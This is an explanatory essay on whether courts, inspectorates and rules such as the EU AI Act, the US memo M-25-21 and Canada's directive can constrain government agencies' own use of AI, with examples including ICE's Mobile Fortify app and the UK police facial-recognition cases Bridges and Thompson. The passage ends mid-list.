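# Who can constrain government use of AI when the government is also the regulator

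## Why governments struggle to regulate their own use of AI

Governments use artificial intelligence to identify faces in a crowd, sort intercepted messages and decide who gets a welfare payment. They also write the laws on AI and run the bodies that enforce them. A regulator can fine a company that breaks those laws or take its product off the market, but a public body that breaks them belongs to the same state as the regulator and often answers to the same ministers. The *deploying agency* is the public body that uses an AI system, such as a police force, a benefits office or an intelligence service. Several other parties might restrain it: courts, inspectorates (public bodies with power to examine other public bodies, such as auditors and data protection authorities), the officials who set contract terms when government buys software, the companies that sell the software, employees who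 refuse to work on it or disclose how it works, and international human rights bodies.

Facial recognition at the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) shows the difficulty. In May 2025 two of its agencies, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection, began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that lets an agent scan a person's face and search for it in several government databases. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes agents using it throughout a campaign of immigration arrests in Minnesota early in 2026. DHS itself lists the app as "high-impact", a label that under White House policy requires an agency to assess the system's potential harm, monitor for that harm, build in a fail-safe and give people a way to appeal. ICE had finished none of the four by January 2026, according to FedScoop's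 *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*, which draws on DHS's public register of AI systems.

The White House budget office had told agencies to "safely discontinue" any high-impact AI system that did not meet its requirements by 3 April 2026. DHS, which is also part of the executive branch, had to follow this rule and kept the record of whether it had. After DHS updated its AI inventory in July, FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* quoted a policy analyst who wanted to know what the non-compliant systems had been doing in the meantime. In October, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concluded that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's own minimal transparency standards.

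### Why one agency can rarely change another

The problem is much older than AI. In *Can the Government Regulate Itself?* (1977), James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal asked what happens when a public goal requires one government agency to change the behaviour of another, and they were pessimistic. *Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions* (Koppell, 1998) sorts their reasons into four obstacles.

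A government regulator usually can't threaten another agency's funding. The federal government can threaten a private hospital's Medicare payments, but the health department can't do the same to Veterans Administration hospitals, because Congress funds them separately. An agency can also defend itself by pointing to its mission. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, had a worse environmental record than most private utilities, but it could point to its job of supplying cheap electricity to poor people. Regulators also lack the powers they have over private companies. An office that polices hiring across government can cancel a contractor's contract or take the contractor to court, but it has no say over another agency's budget, staff or structure. Agencies can also call on allies elsewhere in government when a regulator presses them. Wilson and Rachal thought that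 courts could not step in either, since most constitutional scholars held that judging a dispute between two agencies would breach the separation of powers.

*Regulating Government* (Davies and Probst, 2001), a study of public bodies as polluters, notes that the Supreme Court allowed the United States to sue one of its own commissions in 1949. The Justice Department, which acts as lawyer for nearly all federal agencies, later blocked such suits. From the Reagan administration onwards, it refused to let one agency sue another, on the theory that the president alone settles disputes inside the executive branch. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could still impose orders and penalties on a polluting agency, and the polluting agency could not contest these in court. But some officials described the EPA as "toothless" without the threat of a lawsuit.

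Fining federal agencies is also difficult. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that states could not collect civil fines from the federal government for past breaches of two pollution laws. Seven years later a senator from Alaska, angry about a penalty against an Army base in his state, added a clause to a spending bill that barred the Defense Department from paying environmental penalties without specific approval from Congress. Davies and Probst also noticed that several federal officials they interviewed said "we" and "us" when talking about another agency, a habit that no statute would fix.

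### Testing the claim

Koppell objects that Wilson and Rachal drew their examples only from public bodies. Private firms also lobby, and their regulators also juggle competing goals. In practice, cutting off a private hospital's funds is a blunt and politically unlikely threat. If companies are just as hard to regulate, Wilson and Rachal's examples could all be accurate and still show only that regulation is hard, not that government is especially hard to regulate.

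In a small test, Koppell compared sixteen published case studies, eight of public bodies and eight of private ones. He coded each on the structure of the regulator, the aim of the rules, the enforcement tools, the tone of the relationship and the activity of the courts. He found no stark difference between the two groups. Regulators relied on penalties equally often in both. Their relations with public bodies were more often cooperative (four cases against two), but Koppell admits he cannot tell whether this means that regulation works better there or that the regulators have become too lenient.

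Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, made the comparison on a far larger scale. They argue that a firm can often pass the expense of compliance on to its customers, while a public manager has to secure the money through politics. A firm that breaks the rules risks losing market share or even going out of business, but the EPA could not credibly threaten to shut down the US Navy. Fining a public agency also takes money from the public that the regulator is supposed to protect. And because agencies tend to win when they appeal to legislators or judges, punishing them is riskier for the regulator. The theory therefore predicts that public bodies will commit more violations than firms and receive milder penalties.

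They chose two environmental laws that cover public and private operators doing the same work. For the Clean Air Act, they followed 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they followed 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. They used regression models to separate the effect of public ownership from other factors, such as a facility's size, its past violations, the poverty of the surrounding county, and the state and year.

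| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Air: any non-compliance | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Air: high-priority violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Water: health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Water: monitoring and reporting violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Air: any punitive measure after a violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Air: fine after a violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
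| Water: formal enforcement after a violation | 3% less likely | No |

These are relative differences, and some are small in absolute terms. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals were out of compliance in a given year, so 9% more means roughly one extra facility in a hundred. The evidence on violations is fairly good, but the evidence on leniency comes mostly from fines for air pollution. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air analysis to every kind of facility, public facilities still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Davies and Probst, using rougher data, had earlier concluded that public bodies did better than private ones on drinking water. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky warned against reading the study as a case for privatisation, which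 can reduce accountability.

The study's reasoning about costs probably carries over to AI, but its percentages do not. Water utilities take samples and file reports, so a regulator has a record of violations, whereas nobody keeps a comparable count of unlawful face searches. Local governments owned about 95% of the public water utilities in the study, and a federal or state regulator oversaw them. A national data regulator facing its own interior ministry is in a weaker position. There is also no private intelligence service to serve as the comparison group. These three differences mostly suggest that the problem is worse for AI.

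The widest gap in violations in the table was in procedural duties, such as taking samples on time and telling the public the results. These duties most resemble what governments now ask of agencies that use AI, such as impact assessments, registers and notices. The little evidence on AI is consistent with this pattern. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a paper on AI governance, cites a search of public records that could verify the implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements. Some of the rest may have been implemented without a public record, but that is little better for outsiders, who cannot verify it.

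### Judicial review and the three-step test

In Koppell's small sample, courts played an active part in four of the eight public cases and only two of the eight private ones, which contradicts the pessimists on this point. Six cases prove very little, but Koppell gives a good reason to expect this pattern. People can bring rights claims against the state that they cannot easily bring against a company. Even when two agencies cannot sue each other, a citizen can often sue either of them.

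The usual way to challenge a public body in court is judicial review, which examines whether the body acted lawfully, not whether it acted wisely. An English court will ask whether the body had the legal power to act, whether it followed a fair procedure, and whether any reasonable body could have reached the same decision. US federal courts ask similar questions under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The claimant first needs standing, the legal entitlement to bring the case, which usually means showing that the decision affected them. If they win, the court chooses a remedy. It might halt the practice, order the deletion of data or award compensation, or it might only declare that the agency broke the law.

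Human rights law adds a more demanding test. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 states, protects private life. Most European challenges to government AI rely on it or on its counterpart in EU law. Once a claimant shows that the state has interfered with this right, the government must justify the interference in three steps.

1. The interference needs a legal basis of sufficient quality. Some domestic law must authorise it, and people must be able to find that law, foresee roughly how officials will apply it, and rely on it for protection against arbitrary use. A secret manual fails. A published power that leaves each officer free to scan whomever they like probably fails too.
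2. It needs a legitimate aim. Article 8 lists the acceptable ones, among them national security, public safety, the prevention of crime and the country's economic well-being. Governments seldom lose here, because almost any use of AI by police or a benefits office fits somewhere on the list.
3. It must be necessary and proportionate, which means that it answers a pressing social need and goes no further than the aim justifies. Judges ask whether something less intrusive would have worked, and weigh the benefit to the public against the burden on the people affected. They often give governments some latitude, especially on national security.

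What a government must do after losing in court depends on which step it lost on. If the legal basis was too vague, the government can write a clearer rule itself and switch the system back on. If the use was disproportionate, a clearer rule is not enough, and the agency has to scan fewer people, keep less data or stop. American courts have no general equivalent of the proportionality step. They rely mainly on due process, particular statutes and the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches.

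### Who is affected, and who can find out

A right to sue is of little use to people who do not know that anything happened. How likely they are to know differs sharply between policing, welfare and intelligence.

Police AI affects both suspects and anyone who walks past a camera. Some of them find out because an officer stops them or a prosecutor has to disclose the evidence at trial. A passer-by whose face matched nobody on the watchlist won't find out unless the police put up a sign. Even people scanned with an agent's phone may not know it. Biometric Update's *ICE's use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* reports that a DHS privacy document acknowledges ICE's Mobile Fortify app collects faces, fingerprints and location without notice or consent.

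People who claim welfare learn the outcome when they get a letter refusing a payment or demanding one back. The letter may not mention that software produced the decision, and many recipients cannot afford a lawyer. But a faulty system sends the same bad letter to thousands of people, so advice centres and journalists can spot the pattern.

Intelligence agencies may process data on many people, and they tell none of them. Someone who only suspects surveillance will struggle to show standing to sue. That leaves oversight to the few people with access: inspectors and legislators with security clearance, the agency's own staff, and sometimes the company that supplied the software.

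Immigration control resembles both benefits administration and intelligence work. An asylum seeker applies and gets a decision, much like a benefits claimant, but the secrecy is closer to that of an intelligence service. *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) describes a US tool that flags asylum applications for extra scrutiny. Applicants do not learn of the flag, and officers need special authorisation to raise the tool's findings in an interview. For years, ICE also used a "Hurricane Score", from one to five, to estimate whether a person would abscond. DHS did not give the score to the person or their lawyer, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five findings from an analysis*. ICE has since retired the score.

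### Five questions to ask of any mechanism

Courts, inspectorates, contracts, vendors, employees and international bodies work in such different ways that a common set of questions helps in comparing them.

1. Can it learn of the use? ICE had roughly 42 AI tools in its internal records in May 2024, when the public register showed 23. Mackler takes the figures from records that campaigners obtained by suing, and adds that DHS decides for itself which systems are too sensitive to list.
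2. Is it independent of the user? The power to classify a system can matter as much as the power to punish. Officials in the DHS register had moved 46 active systems out of the high-impact category that policy presumed for them, almost as many as the 51 they left in it, by FedScoop's count in January 2026.
3. Can it order a stop? An auditor can publish a damning report and watch the deploying agency carry on. A judge can issue an injunction, though some prefer to declare a practice unlawful and give the government time to repair it.
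4. How fast does it act? Mobile Fortify had been in use for about eight months when it first appeared in the public register. Leaked emails had exposed it far sooner: the references in EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025), a protest by privacy and civil liberties groups, include a news report from June 2025, within two months of the app's introduction.
5. Does it survive retaliation or a change in the law? A government can cut an inspector's budget, dismiss an employee or drop a supplier. It can also ask the legislature to undo a defeat. The TVA lost a series of administrative rulings and court decisions over its Tellico Dam, as Konisky and Teodoro recount, and then obtained an exemption for the dam through legislation.

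## The rules governments write for their own AI, and the exemptions

The Tennessee Valley Authority needed new legislation to exempt its dam from the rules, but agencies that use AI seldom do, because the rules on government AI usually contain their own exemptions. The European Union's AI Act is a law that binds both companies and public bodies. In the United States, federal agencies follow a memorandum from the White House budget office, and in Canada they follow a directive from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees how departments run themselves. The memorandum and the directive are instructions that the executive branch gives itself and can rewrite without asking the legislature.

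### The EU AI Act

The Act bans a few uses of AI outright and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. Many of these would be run mainly by states, such as tools for policing, border control, the courts and public benefits. The Act calls the agency that uses a system its "deployer" and whoever developed the system its "provider".

The broadest exemption is in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act. Under the amended text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act does not apply to AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever does the work. A private contractor that runs software for an intelligence service is therefore exempt too. The Council of Europe's AI convention has a similar exemption. Because the Act's exemption is limited to AI used "exclusively" for these purposes, if an intelligence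 service lends a face-matching tool to detectives who investigate burglaries, the Act covers the detectives' use. But national security remains the responsibility of each member state, so the government that wants the exemption also makes the first judgement about whether it applies.

Article 5 bans police from using live facial recognition, which it calls "real-time remote biometric identification", in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. If they meet several conditions, police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

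1. The member state must have passed a law that allows this use. Without one, the ban is complete.
2. The police force must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. In urgent cases, registration can come later.
3. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, with limits on time, place and the people sought. In an emergency, police can start first and apply within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results.
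4. Police must notify two regulators of each use, and the regulators report yearly to the European Commission.

The third condition is the strictest of the four because it requires approval from somebody outside the police force. But the ban is narrow. Running last week's CCTV footage through the same software is "post-remote" identification, which the Act treats as high-risk but does not ban. From December 2027, Article 26 will require a judge or another authority to approve many of these searches too. The ban also covers only law enforcement, so it does not apply to a public body that scans faces for another purpose.

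Article 6(3) exempts a system on the high-risk list from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task or preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider makes this judgement itself and must document it. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, meaning that they use personal data to evaluate things such as a person's reliability or behaviour. It is therefore unavailable for nearly all government risk scores for suspects, migrants and benefit claimants.

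Public bodies that deploy high-risk systems must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 of the EU AI Act. They describe how they will use the system, whom it will affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must send the result to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but they do not need its approval. Article 49 also requires them to register the use in the EU database. Entries on policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that the public cannot see, though the Commission and the national supervisors can. In these fields, Article 74 requires the supervisor to be the national data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence.

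A supervisor can order an agency to correct an unlawful system or stop using it, but may not be able to fine the agency. Article 99(8) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, leaves each member state to decide "to what extent administrative fines may be imposed on public authorities", and a government can choose not to allow any. A company that breaches Article 5 risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU's own institutions can be fined too, but the law firm CMS puts their maximum at €1.5 million. Since the public pays such fines anyway, exempting agencies may matter less than it seems, as long as supervisors use their power to order agencies to stop using unlawful systems.

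### What applies now

Most of the duties on deploying agencies have not started, because the EU postponed them in July 2026 through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, calls the new schedule the most important change in practical terms. The dates below come mainly from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026.

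| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 5 bans, including live facial recognition by police | 2 February 2025 |
| Penalties, including each state's choice on fining public bodies | 2 August 2025 |
| Most other rules, and the start of enforcement | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as policing and benefits | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

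Public authorities may have even longer to bring high-risk systems already in use into line, because the Act as adopted in 2024 gave them until August 2030. A police force seeking approval for live facial recognition already needs a rights impact assessment, because Article 5 makes it a condition, but a force that searches recorded footage does not need one under the Act until December 2027.

The recitals of the European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), attribute the implementation problems to late technical standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and procedures. The first reason is fair, because the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and the first harmonised standard came out only in October 2026. The second is more awkward, because governments were slow to set up the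 bodies that would supervise their own agencies, among others, and this delay helped those agencies get another sixteen months.

The package also weakened a duty already in force. Deployers previously had to do their best to ensure that staff had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy, but now they only have to take measures to support it.

### The US memorandum and its deadline

The American rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum better known as M-25-21. Russell Vought signed it as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. A companion memo, M-25-22, covers purchasing.

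M-25-21 reserves its strictest duties for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects someone's rights, safety, or access to things such as housing, credit or government services. Fifteen categories are presumed to qualify, including face searches in public places, risk assessments of immigrants, detection of benefit fraud, and hiring and firing in the federal workforce.

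For each high-impact use, the deploying agency must test the system before launch and write an impact assessment. A colleague who did not work on the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight, take feedback, and offer the people affected a human review and an appeal where appropriate. An agency that has not done all this must stop using the system, unless one of these exceptions applies:

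- **Determination.** An official can conclude in writing that a use on the presumed list does not actually meet the definition. The document goes to the agency's own Chief AI Officer, and to OMB if it asks.
- **Waiver.** The Chief AI Officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year.
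- **Pilot.** Trials of limited scale and duration are exempt once the Chief AI Officer certifies them.
- **Intelligence and national security.** Intelligence agencies are exempt from the high-impact rules, and the memo does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system. The Defense Department does not have to list its individual uses of AI in the public inventory.

The Chief AI Officer, who decides on waivers and pilots, is also supposed to "champion" the agency's AI goals. M-25-21 provides some checks on this conflict of roles by barring the officer from delegating waivers and requiring the agency to publish a summary of each waiver and determination. Some agencies are stricter. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. But the memo creates no rights for the public, so someone harmed by an untested system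 cannot rely on the memo alone to sue.

After the April 2026 deadline passed, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Veterans Affairs showed the most progress. It filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to development. The Labor Department reported that it had paused or ended every use that fell short. Other answers were less convincing. NASA said its only high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring and no independent review. The State Department listed no appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. Homeland Security, Justice, Health, Commerce and Transportation had posted no update.

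Agencies rarely used waivers, the most closely controlled of the exceptions. FedScoop found one, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Energy Department had not classed as high-impact. More often, agencies reclassified tools as not high-impact. The Energy Department did this for two Microsoft Copilot tools, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records system. These decisions may well have been right, since office assistants are rarely used to decide anyone's rights. But FedScoop noted that Customs and Border Protection gave no justification for downgrading a tool called Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity.

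Much therefore depends on what "principal basis" means. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM reasons that when an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work, that review justifies the decision. OPM's chief information officer described the guidance as help for "overly cautious" agencies. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the clarity but objected that a tool can summarise candidates, recommend some of them and heavily influence who gets the job without the required safeguards.

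Anex-Ries has the stronger argument. Under M-25-21, AI can count as high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. OPM accepts that oversight alone is not enough, but its test depends on how thoroughly the official reviews the case, and no outsider checks that. Staff cuts also make thorough review harder. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes an Agriculture Department IT manager who told a conference in October that "we just don't have the resources anymore". He was talking mainly about AI agents on the department's networks, and he wanted tight limits on what they could do. A Customs and Border Protection adviser at the same event defended human review. But an agency without enough staff to supervise its software will probably not have enough to review job applications carefully.

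### Canada's directive

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019. It covers systems that make an administrative decision or assist the official who makes it, so a department can't avoid the directive by having an official make the final decision. It exempts systems still in testing and those that departments developed or bought before April 2020.

The department answers a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which produces a risk score as a percentage of the maximum. Each quarter of the scale corresponds to an impact level, from I (little or no impact, easily reversed) to IV (very high impact, irreversible). Outside experts or other qualified reviewers must examine any system at level II or above. At levels III and IV a human must make the final decision, and a level IV system also needs approval from the Treasury Board.

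A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for mitigation gets a 15% deduction from the system's raw score. A system with a raw score of 55% would then fall from level III, where a human must make the final decision, to level II, where that is not required. The deduction rewards good preparation, but it can also remove the strongest safeguard from a system that started out as high-risk.

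Departments must publish their assessments, but by early 2024, five years after the directive took effect, they had published fewer than thirty. Researchers at Western University in Ontario had by then counted about 300 automated tools that federal bodies had used or tried. Many of these would fall outside the directive, but outsiders can't tell how many. The directive is enforced through internal management and provides no fines.

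### How complete the public registers are

A public register is supposed to let outsiders check all this. The American inventory is the largest, but even its growth is hard to measure. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 3,611 uses, up 105% from 1,757 the year before. ExecutiveGov's *Artificial intelligence. OMB’s latest inventory shows rapid growth in federal AI use* puts the earlier figure at about 2,133, which would make the rise roughly 70%. A Brookings Institution researcher told FedScoop that the increase was "probably both" better reporting and more AI, "and also NASA."

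Better reporting played a part. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* reports that the number of participating agencies rose from 21 in 2023 to 41 in 2025. OMB also created a separate category for common commercial tools, so agencies no longer describe each one individually.

Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* says that a typical inventory entry has a one-sentence description and that agencies apply the high-impact label inconsistently. Entries may also be wrong. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the Department of Homeland Security did not verify whether the uses in its inventory were correctly characterised. Canada published its first federal AI register only in November 2025, with about 400 systems.

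These registers are still useful, though they work best for systems that an agency is willing to describe. Without them, nobody outside the agencies could have noticed that NASA's account of its safeguards did not match its inventory.

### An example: ranking benefit claimants for fraud checks

Suppose a national benefits office buys software that scores every claimant for likelihood of fraud, and its investigators start with the highest scores. The office will probably argue that the software makes no decisions, since an investigator looks into each case.

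This argument is weak in the EU. The high-risk list includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The office could argue that choosing whom to investigate comes before any of these steps, and a court might have to settle the point. But if the system is on the list, the office can't call it merely preparatory, because it profiles people.

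US rules presume that fraud detection is covered, but only when the AI is a principal basis for an action. If the office classes the investigator's judgement as the real basis, the duties do not apply. Canada's directive would probably cover a system like this, which assists an official's judgement, but the department itself fills in the questionnaire that sets the impact level.

| | What the office must do | Who checks | If the office does nothing |
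|---|---|---|---|
| EU | From December 2027: assess the effect on rights, register the use, provide human oversight, inform claimants | A market surveillance authority that the member state chooses | An order to correct or stop; a fine only if national law allows it |
| US | Now, if high-impact: test, assess, monitor, train staff, provide oversight and appeals | A reviewer inside the agency, its Chief AI Officer, and OMB | It must stop using the system, but claimants can't enforce the memo |
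| Canada | Now: publish an assessment, notify claimants, explain decisions; peer review from level II | The department, peer reviewers and the Treasury Board's staff | Internal management measures |

A European office that ignored the Act's high-risk duties today would face no penalty under the Act, though data protection law would still apply. In the US, M-25-21 binds only federal agencies, while states run unemployment insurance and much of the rest of the welfare system. The right to appeal may not help a claimant whom investigators wrongly pick out, question for months and then clear. There may be no adverse decision to appeal against, even if the same score flags the claimant again the next year.

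### The case for exemptions

Governments have good reasons for some of these exemptions. If a benefits office published the factors in its fraud score, fraudsters could adjust their claims to avoid detection, and a terrorist suspect could use details of a surveillance tool to evade it. Police looking for an abducted child cannot wait a week for a committee's decision. Systems exempt from an AI rule can also still be subject to other rules. M-25-21 refers national security systems to the Defense Department's policies on responsible AI and autonomous weapons, and to ethics principles for the intelligence agencies.

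The first two arguments, secrecy and urgency, can justify a different kind of check, but not the absence of any check. The AI Act has a provision for each case. Its database has a non-public section that supervisors can read, so a secret system can still have an outside supervisor. Its 24-hour rule lets police act at once and still answer to a judge the next day.

Whether other channels can replace an independent supervisor depends on who controls them. The policies that M-25-21 refers to can't, because they come from the same executive branch that uses the systems. Parliamentary committees, specialist courts and inspectors might replace one if they have the access and technical skill to examine AI.

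Neither secrecy nor urgency justifies letting an agency skip testing a tool that ranks job applicants. Workload is a better argument for exemptions, because fully assessing every office chatbot would take staff away from the systems that can do real damage. Agencies therefore need some way to decide which systems get a full assessment, but the EU and the US both leave the first decision to someone with an interest in the outcome. The EU at least doesn't allow this exemption for systems that profile people, whatever the provider thinks of the risk. An equivalent American rule would treat any tool that scores or ranks individuals for an official decision as high-impact, even when an official makes the final choice.

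## Courts and police use of AI

Britain is outside the EU's AI Act, and Parliament has never passed a law specifically on police use of facial recognition. Forces in England and Wales rely on their general powers, on data protection and equality law, and on policies they write themselves. Two lawsuits have tested whether these are enough. South Wales Police lost the first in 2020, and London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) won the second in 2026 with a policy it had rewritten in the meantime.

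### The stages of a judicial review

Anyone who wants to challenge a police force in court first needs standing. English courts usually accept a claimant with a "sufficient interest" in the matter, which includes many campaign groups. A claim under the Human Rights Act is harder to bring because the claimant must be a victim, someone whose own rights the force has affected or is likely to affect. Live facial recognition makes this requirement fairly easy to meet, since the cameras scan everyone who walks past. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, said he had been six to ten feet from a police van with cameras on it and had seen no warning sign.

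The claimant must act promptly, normally within three months, and a judge then decides whether the case is arguable enough to go ahead. If it is, the force owes the court a "duty of candour", which means it must explain truthfully how it made its decisions and hand over the documents the court needs, including unhelpful ones. It doesn't have to disclose all its files, and judges mostly work from written statements, with little questioning of witnesses. This process suits disputes about what a policy allows much better than disputes about how often the software is wrong.

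Legal challenges to police use of AI rely mainly on three bodies of law. Human rights law requires any use that interferes with people's rights to have a legal basis, pursue a legitimate aim and be proportionate. Data protection law requires a police force to assess the risks of intrusive processing before it starts. The public sector equality duty, in the Equality Act 2010, requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect people of different races, sexes and other protected groups.

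A claimant who wins may not get the system switched off, because the judge can choose only to declare that the police force broke the law. Losing claimants usually have to pay the other side's legal costs as well as their own, so most such cases need backing from a campaign group or a crowdfunding appeal.

### Bridges and South Wales Police

The Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) describes how the force's facial recognition system worked. Cameras on vans or poles captured the faces of passers-by, and software turned each face into a set of numbers, compared it with the faces on a watchlist, and produced a similarity score. If the score passed a threshold, an officer compared the two pictures and decided whether to send colleagues to stop the person. The force could set the threshold itself. Lowering it identifies more of the people the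 police are looking for but also produces more false alarms.

South Wales Police used the system about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019 and may have scanned 500,000 faces. The software immediately deleted the data of anyone who didn't match. On 21 December 2017, when Bridges says he walked past the cameras in a Cardiff shopping street, the force was looking for one suspect in a serious crime, 382 people wanted on warrants and 536 other suspects. This last group was in effect everyone else suspected of a crime in the force's area. Eight hours of scanning produced ten possible matches, two of them wrong, and two arrests. Bridges also complained about a deployment three months later outside a defence trade fair. One watchlist that day consisted of people police had arrested at the event the year before.

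He lost in the High Court in 2019. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for him on three grounds.

1. The interference with private life was not "in accordance with the law", because the force's policies left officers too free to choose whom to look for and where to put the cameras.
2. The data protection impact assessment was defective as a consequence, since it had not dealt properly with that breach.
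3. The force had breached the equality duty. It had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

Tomlinson (2020) called *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* the first successful legal challenge to police use of live facial recognition. But the court rejected Bridges' argument that the two deployments at issue were disproportionate. The force therefore lost because its rules were vague and its product was untested, both of which it could fix, not because it had scanned half a million people to find a few.

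The Court of Appeal made three declarations, one for each breach, but did not order the police force to stop. Each side paid its own costs, as agreed beforehand. Both sides had treated the case as a way to get early guidance while the technology was still being trialled, so the mild remedy is not surprising. The declarations covered the force's "ongoing" use of the technology as well as its use on the two dates, so continuing unchanged would have risked an injunction.

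### Thompson, Carlo and the Metropolitan Police

In February 2024 the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a picture of his brother. The brother was on the watchlist because he was on bail, suspected of seriously injuring Thompson. Officers held Thompson for more than 20 minutes and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. That May he began a legal challenge with Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, who said she had stayed away from protests where the police were using the cameras.

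The Met had already planned to review its policy, and it asked the court to pause the case until the review was finished. It admitted that parts of the policy made its approach seem more permissive than it intended. *AI and Policing*, a post on Panopticon, the blog of the barristers' chambers that supplied some of the Met's lawyers, says the Met had "a big advantage" over South Wales Police because it could read the Bridges judgment and see what had troubled the court. The Met adopted its new policy on 11 September 2024, and the judges considered only that version.

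The new policy allows live facial recognition in three situations, which it calls use cases:

- **Use Case A:** crime hotspots, and hotspots for missing people.
- **Use Case B:** protective security, for instance at major events or critical national infrastructure.
- **Use Case C:** places where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person is likely to be.

The argument in court was mostly about crime hotspots. As the law lecturer William Page explains on the legal blog Inforrm, the Met lays a grid of hexagons over London and scores each one on three years of crime data. A hexagon counts as a hotspot if its crime rate is in the top 25% for its Command Unit, one of the Met's policing districts. Officers also draw on the force's "operational experience". For these deployments, a watchlist can include five categories of people, defined by types of offence or by court orders. Every deployment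 needs authorisation and a written assessment of proportionality, which must consider whether the cameras might deter people from protesting.

| | South Wales Police (2020) | Metropolitan Police (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who could be on a watchlist | Suspects and wanted people, but also anyone "of possible interest" for intelligence | At crime hotspots, five categories tied to offences or court orders |
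| Where the cameras could go | No clear criteria | Only where one of three use cases applies |
| Equality duty | Breach | Not part of the claim |
| Proportionality | Claimant argued it and lost | Not part of the claim |
| Outcome | Three declarations | Claim dismissed |

Thompson and Carlo argued that the hotspot rule would let the police put cameras across more than half of London, and that "operational experience" could mean an officer's hunch. The High Court rejected both points in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* on 21 April 2026. The judges read "operational experience" as the knowledge of the force as a whole, which officers apply alongside crime data. They also held that a broad power can be lawful as long as clear rules prevent arbitrary decisions, meaning those based on "whim, caprice, malice or predilection". They found that the Met's rules on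 why, whom and where to scan together prevented such decisions.

The judges were probably right about foreseeability, which is an easy test to meet. The hexagon map constrains individual officers, who can't put a van outside a mosque just because they want to, but it constrains the force much less. The threshold is relative, so every district has hotspots however safe it is, and a fall in crime across London wouldn't remove any of them. A clear rule that allowed scanning on a great many streets could also pass the foreseeability test. Any limit on the total amount of scanning has to come from proportionality, which nobody asked the court to consider.

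The court left several other questions open too, either because the claimants did not raise them or because they fell outside a challenge to the policy:

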